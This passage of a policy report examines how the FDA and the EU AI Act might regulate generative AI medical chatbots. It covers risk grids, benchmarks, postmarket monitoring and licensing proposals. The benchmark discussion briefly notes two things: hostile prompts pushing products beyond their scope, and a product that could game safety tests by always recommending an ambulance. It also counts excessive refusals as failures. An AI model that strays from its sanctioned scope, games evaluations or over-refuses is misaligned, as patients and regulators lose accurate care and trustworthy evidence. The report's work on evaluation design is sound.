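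The duty to inform other companies is more useful in medicine. A firm like UpDoc, or a hospital building its own tool, could use the information to fill some of the gaps that MHRA described. However, the Act exempts developers of many open-source models from that duty unless the models pose systemic risk. Hospitals may prefer open-source models because they can run them without sending patient data elsewhere.

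A hospital that fine-tunes a model will rarely take over the developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far beyond any hospital's budget. The two sets of duties therefore usually fall on different organisations, and one set could change without the other. If lawmakers move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act, the company behind Version C would no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk rules directly, but the developer of its language model would still have to tell the company about the model's limits.

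## Proposals to change risk tiers for open-ended systems

The AI Act's duties for model developers do not change device classes. Those classes assume that a maker can say what its product does, which is hard when patients can ask the product anything. In August 2026, the FDA asked the public whether it should assess such products differently. Some doctors and academics want to go further and license AI much as American states license clinicians.

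### The case against fixed tiers

A program that finds lung nodules accepts only CT scans, so its maker can test it on a representative sample of them. Version C of the imaginary application tells patients whether to go to hospital, and nobody can draw up a representative sample of everything they might type into it. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as saying that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

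A product's function can also change during a conversation. A patient might start by asking what causes palpitations, which is a request for general information. Ten messages later, after mentioning chest pain, the patient might ask whether it is safe to wait until morning. Answering that question is triage, even if the maker's purpose statement mentions only health information.

The product can change without its maker doing anything. Many companies build on another developer's language model, and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that they may know little about how the developer trained or updates it. An update that made the model more reassuring could cause Version C to miss more emergencies, while its class and paperwork stayed the same.

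### The case for keeping them

Because fixed tiers are predictable, a company can usually work out its product's class before writing any software and then estimate what the evidence will cost.

Tiers based on function also treat products alike if they can do the same harm. A wrong insulin dose is equally dangerous whether it comes from a formula or a language model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes FDA's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

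A company can often fit an existing tier by narrowing its product, as UpDoc did when it left insulin doses to a fixed calculator. It can also use a predetermined change control plan for planned updates. Neither approach helps much if the product's selling point is that patients can ask it anything.

Most objections concern the tests attached to the risk tiers more than the tiers themselves. Few would argue that software that gives people advice about chest pain belongs in the lowest class, but it is much less clear what its maker should have to prove. FDA's proposals mainly address that second question.

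### What FDA published in August 2026

On 18 August, FDA's device centre released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions, under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The paper followed a public meeting of FDA's outside advisers in November 2024. The comment period ended on 19 October.

The discussion paper is not draft or final guidance. FDA says the paper does not set out what evidence companies will need or address whether the agency has the legal power to adopt its ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, and the first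 change control plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

If FDA does the same again, the first few generative devices it authorises could influence later companies more than the paper does. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but no generative ones yet. That is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's announcement that its cleared app uses language models to talk to patients. Perhaps FDA does not count a device as generative when the language model handles only the conversation.

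### The two-axis grid

FDA proposes to assess risk along two axes. The first is the device's activity, which has four levels:

1. It gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a risk score for a future heart attack.
2. It directs the user to act, for example by strongly recommending emergency care.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes action entirely by itself.

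The second axis is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. FDA's examples show that the same kind of activity can carry very different risks:

| Activity | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Takes action | Prescribes an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke |

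The international risk matrix also combines the software's role with the patient's situation, but the highest role it lists is treating or diagnosing, with no separate level for software that acts alone. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares FDA's grid to the usual engineering method of multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. In this comparison, autonomy stands in for probability because more autonomous software leaves fewer people to catch a mistake. Autonomy is only a rough guide to probability, because a simple dose calculator that acts alone may be wrong far less often than a chatbot that only gives advice.

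FDA would judge how directive a product is by its substance. According to Hall Render, an output can become more directive by being more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. For a chatbot, FDA is considering whole, realistic conversations, because an exchange that starts with information can end with instructions.

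A device's risk rating may also depend on who uses it. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA may rate the risk higher for patients than for health professionals because patients may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. It asks a similar question about generalists who use software meant for specialist problems. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that measurements and laboratory results could rank higher on the consequences axis, even when they don't direct anyone to act, because users often can't check them.

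These changes would make a regulated product's risk rating depend less on its maker's wording. But FDA would apply the grid only to devices, and it would still decide whether a product qualifies as a device mainly from its intended use. So a general chatbot whose maker disclaims any medical purpose might never be rated on the grid, however directive its answers are.

### Versions A, B and C on the grid

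FDA has not published detailed criteria for placing products, so the positions below are estimates.

| Version | A device in the United States? | Activity | Harm from an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: summarises a consultation | Probably not | Gives information | Usually limited, but severe if a serious omission goes unnoticed |
| B: lists diagnoses for a doctor | Not if it meets the four criteria for decision support | Mostly gives information; directs action if it urges one treatment | Severe for some patients |
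| C: tells a patient whether to go to hospital | Yes | Directs action | Severe |

The grid may never apply to Version A, since FDA acknowledges that some documentation tools are outside device law. Oddly, the combined rules could also put Version B outside both device law and the grid if its maker discloses enough for a doctor to check the basis of each diagnosis, even though its mistakes can be as serious as Version C's. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) observes that FDA borrows independent review from its decision support rules, though the two frameworks don't match exactly.

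If Version C sends too few people to hospital, some will die at home. If it sends everyone, it will fill emergency departments and people may stop trusting its advice. FDA is considering both kinds of error, which would stop a company from making its product look safe by having it always recommend an ambulance.

None of these positions corresponds to a device class. Covington finds it unclear how the grid relates to classes I to III, or how much evidence FDA would want for each part. Version C would probably still go through De Novo and, if successful, be placed in class II. The grid could be useful within that class, where FDA has accepted both a prospective trial and studies of stored scans. It might give companies a clearer reason why one product needs a trial and another doesn't.

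### Ten kinds of benchmark

FDA's plan for testing, which it calls a competency-based approach, borrows from the way doctors qualify. A medical school can't examine students on every patient they will meet, so it tests a range of skills and then supervises the students in practice. FDA's approach begins with benchmarking, which means running the product through large sets of prepared tests outside patient care.

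The paper lists ten elements, and a company would use those that fit its product's intended use and risk. Innolitics gives the fullest account of them:

| Group | Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon the product escalates, and whether it reassures or alarms people wrongly |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Whether hostile prompts, emotional pressure or long conversations push it beyond its purpose; excessive refusals also count as failures |
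| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, drug interactions, contraindications and special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, missing diagnoses and settling on one diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Numbers and measurements | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
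| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording and users' overreliance |
| Generalisability | Reliability | Repeated questions, different wording or order, and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Results across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic systems | Multi-step action | Safe planning, detection of faulty tools, and human approval before irreversible steps |

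The company would test the finished product, including its instructions and guardrails, because a language model can behave differently inside different products. Experts independent of the company and the model's developer would grade the answers. FDA suggests another language model could do some of the grading if it met the same standard of independence.

The scope test is the most interesting for classification. At present a company writes a purpose statement, sometimes with a disclaimer, and a regulator has to decide whether to believe it. Under the test, the company would still choose the purpose but would have to show that its product stays within it when users try to push it further. Weissman and colleagues did something similar when they instructed language models to give only advice outside device law, and the models failed. Counting excessive refusals as failures would also discourage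 companies from passing the test with a product so cautious that patients turn to a general chatbot.

According to *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), the main advantage of benchmarks is that a reviewer can compare products on the same questions. MedQA, a widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. Public benchmarks have known weaknesses, some of which FDA lists in the paper. A model may have seen the answers during training, strong models may all score near the maximum, and the questions may not resemble real patients' cases.

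Lenz, who advises device companies, thinks FDA may have renamed verification and validation, the usual checks that a device meets its specifications and its users' needs. She also says FDA leaves a larger gap by not explaining how a company should set the pass mark for a product with open-ended outputs. For example, a company can't use a test for missed heart attacks to judge whether its product is good enough until someone decides how many misses per thousand are acceptable.

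FDA suggests comparing the product with clinicians. The standard could be a panel whose consensus reflects accepted care or, in a phrase from the paper quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, "a median clinician in practice". This is a sensible starting point, since human doctors would also fail a standard of perfection. But a product could match the median doctor on average and still occasionally make mistakes that hardly any doctor would make. It is also unclear how the standard would fit with liability for harm, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

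### Five ways to confirm the results

FDA accepts that a good benchmark score may not carry over to real use. It lists five methods of clinical confirmation, which Innolitics ranks in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The company runs the product on stored inputs from real patients, with some synthetic cases if real ones are scarce.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The product works in a live clinic, but its outputs don't affect care.
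3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors play patients and talk to the product.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the product's outputs in real cases.
5. **A prospective study.** Researchers plan the study in advance and follow patients through it, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Not every device would need the fifth. Shadow deployment could reveal most of what a reviewer needs to know about software that drafts reports from scans. It would reveal less about Version C, because the main question is what patients do after reading the advice, and patients never see the advice in shadow deployment.

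In the Oxford study, people using language models did far worse than the models did alone. Tests with standardised patients would expose some of that gap at modest cost, but could miss part of it because a trained actor may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened person. There is a strong case for testing a product like Version C in a prospective study with ordinary users.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

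FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in exchange for closer monitoring once the device is in use. The company might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and check for drift, which is a decline in performance as the patients, the data or the model change.

Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of a product at one moment and can bankrupt a small company before it has any customers, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is not neutral, since it helps AI companies through FDA review and had proposed this trade to the agency in 2024. But it is right about the limits of small studies.

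Suppose Version C handles 300 test emergencies without missing one. By a common statistical approximation, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate is three divided by 300, or 1%. If 50,000 people used it during real emergencies, as many as 500 could get the wrong advice. A company would need a far larger study to rule that out, and monitoring might be the only practical way to learn the true miss rate.

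The proposed methods might not find those 500 people. Repeating a benchmark mostly detects failures that the benchmark already covers. A clinician who reviews a transcript sees what the software told the patient, but not whether the patient had a heart attack the next day. To learn that, the company would need to link conversations to hospital records or follow up with patients, which is expensive and raises privacy problems. Without this information, the trade could replace evidence about harm with evidence about what the software says.

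FDA would also have to act on bad results. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed companies to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness with data collected after sale, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. Lee and colleagues propose a clearance that expires unless the company supplies confirmatory data, which would give FDA more leverage than a promise to keep monitoring.

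FDA is already trying a version of the trade in TEMPO, a pilot that relaxes some requirements while companies collect data. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The pilot could show whether monitoring produces useful evidence, if FDA publishes failures as well as successes.

### Master files for foundation models

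A company that builds on someone else's model may not be able to tell FDA how that model works. To address this, FDA has proposed a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send FDA confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to an arrangement for drugs that lets the maker of a gel capsule tell FDA its ingredients without telling the drug company (MedTech Dive).

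The file might describe the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of patients, and the developer's commitments to announce updates. It would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

The commitment to announce updates could be the most valuable part for the company behind Version C, because advance notice of a new model would let it repeat its tests before patients used the new version. A change control plan might cover some updates, though Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI are hard to specify in advance.

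FDA recognises in the paper that model developers have little incentive to disclose anything. A developer that earns most of its money from office software may not want to prepare a master file for a few medical customers. The AI Act, by contrast, requires many developers to give information to companies that build on their models. A master file also does not change the role of stated purpose, since a general chatbot with an excellent file could still be outside device law.

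### What people told FDA

The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varied advice for FDA, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The main disagreements were predictable from an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, in which similar groups had taken similar positions. Patients had wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups had wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies had wanted FDA to use its existing rules, according to Healthcare Dive.

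The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to plan tests and manage risks, but opposes letting them become "a de facto new classification system". It argues that the statute already determines a device's class and its route to market. It also wants objective criteria and worked examples, since companies might otherwise place similar products differently.

The Chamber worries that a small difference in how a company describes its device would lead to a much heavier regulatory burden, so companies would design products around the category boundaries instead of the risks. This is a good objection to a badly drawn grid, but it applies at least as well to the existing classes, which the Chamber wants to keep.

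The Chamber says FDA should not presume that software is riskier just because its user is a patient. It points out that software that prepares someone for a future appointment is less dangerous than software that tells them to change a medicine today. But FDA could account for that difference through the activity axis and still consider patients' difficulty in spotting errors.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of the specific tasks in a product's intended use. FDA's proposal already ties the tests to intended use, so the practical difference may be small. The word could still cause harm if a hospital assumed that software that passed ten benchmarks could be trusted with any task.

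**Model makers and AI companies.** The Chamber's letter drew partly on feedback from foundation model providers, so it gives some indication of their views. Device makers were fairly relaxed before the deadline. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical, while UpDoc's Sharif Vakili praised the paper and warned that companies could otherwise face a patchwork of rules. Both companies already sell FDA-cleared products, so they have less to fear from regulation than a company that has avoided it.

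Vaidya reported that provider groups asked FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance. The AMA, which represents American doctors, has also called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. Almost everyone in the debate could agree with that, but it is harder to settle who pays for monitoring when a hospital has changed the software's settings or connected it to poor data.

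Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers market them for health (MedTech Dive). Oversight would then no longer depend on a product's stated purpose, as it does under FDA's grid. Regulators would also have to decide how to treat every general-purpose model, including those that people use mostly to write emails. A narrower rule could apply only when a chatbot gives individual medical advice, but it would need a definition of such advice.

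Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring. She thinks vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working well, but said that in her experience "that's not always happening".

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports lawyers' doubts about FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. States license doctors and oversee medical practice, while FDA regulates products. If a company presents its software as the equivalent of a doctor, both the states and FDA could claim authority over it, or each could leave it to the other.

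A product that replaces a doctor's work can still fall under FDA's authority, though it is reasonable to doubt whether software that runs a whole consultation does. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR to do work that an eye specialist would otherwise have done. Whether FDA can require continuous monitoring is a separate question. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, argued earlier that FDA's existing tools were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

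### Licensing AI like a clinician

FDA cites three academic proposals that inspired its approach. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel set out a licensing framework in *JAMA* in 2026. Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal published theirs in *JAMA Health Forum* the same year. Oscar Freyer and colleagues wrote in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own.

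According to Eglovitch, FDA summarises two recent studies as concluding that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for existing device rules. Under their proposals, training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic reassessment and public reporting would replace those rules. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes a similar plan, which treats the technology "as a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device". Its proponents want AI to meet the standards that clinicians must meet before practising independently, though they don't regard doctors' certification as an exact model.

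Freyer and colleagues proposed a more gradual change, in which regulators could at first use enforcement discretion and more flexible routes to market, relying more on data from real use. In the longer term, an AI agent could gain autonomy as evidence showed that it performed well, somewhat as a junior doctor does. FDA's own version is the most cautious of the four because it adopts the exams and supervised practice but keeps them within device law.

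Gradual autonomy is the best part of these proposals. A hospital could let a system draft prescriptions, later let it approve simple ones, and withdraw either permission if errors rose. The comparison with doctors is weaker when it comes to exams. Exams work for people partly because someone who can answer hard questions about medicine can usually also talk to a patient and notice when something is badly wrong. The Oxford results suggest that it isn't safe to assume the same of language models. A system's behavior can also change overnight when its model is updated, and one fault can affect every patient who uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habits affect only that doctor's patients.

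Licensing could make oversight depend less on a system's stated purpose. States require people to have a licence to practise medicine, whatever they call the activity, and could apply the same principle to software. But the law would have to define when software practises medicine, which is one of the questions in Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI. A licence would also need a scope of practice, and if the company applying for the licence chose that scope, the scope would work much like an intended use.

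### Utah's trial of AI prescribing

Utah has tried a limited version of autonomous practice. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The agreement covered about 190 common medicines and left out opioid painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could issue later ones without a doctor's review.

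On FDA's grid, an AI system that renews prescriptions on its own is taking fully autonomous action, but the consequences are mostly limited because another clinician has already chosen the medicine. Renewals are therefore a sensible place to start, though they still carry risk. A patient's kidneys may have failed since the last prescription, or another doctor may have added a drug that interacts with the medicine being renewed.

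Doctronic had told the state that its treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, or all but about four. That figure measures agreement with doctors on a different task, so it can't show how safely the software renews prescriptions. The review of 250 renewals covers the right task, but even if doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%. A useful trial would also report how often patients were harmed or needed their medicine changed afterwards, and compare those rates with the rates for patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions.

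Utah could relax its own rules for the trial under its programme for testing AI with temporary exemptions, but it could not exempt the software from federal device law. A state licence therefore adds a second decision but does not replace the federal category. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would make this explicit by allowing AI to prescribe only if both the state and FDA had authorised it.

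Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, which would regulate these tools without treating them as commercial devices (RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*). These centres have the patients and specialists to test their tools properly. Under this plan, a tool's category would depend partly on who built it and where, so the same language model with the same instructions could face different rules at a university hospital and a community hospital.
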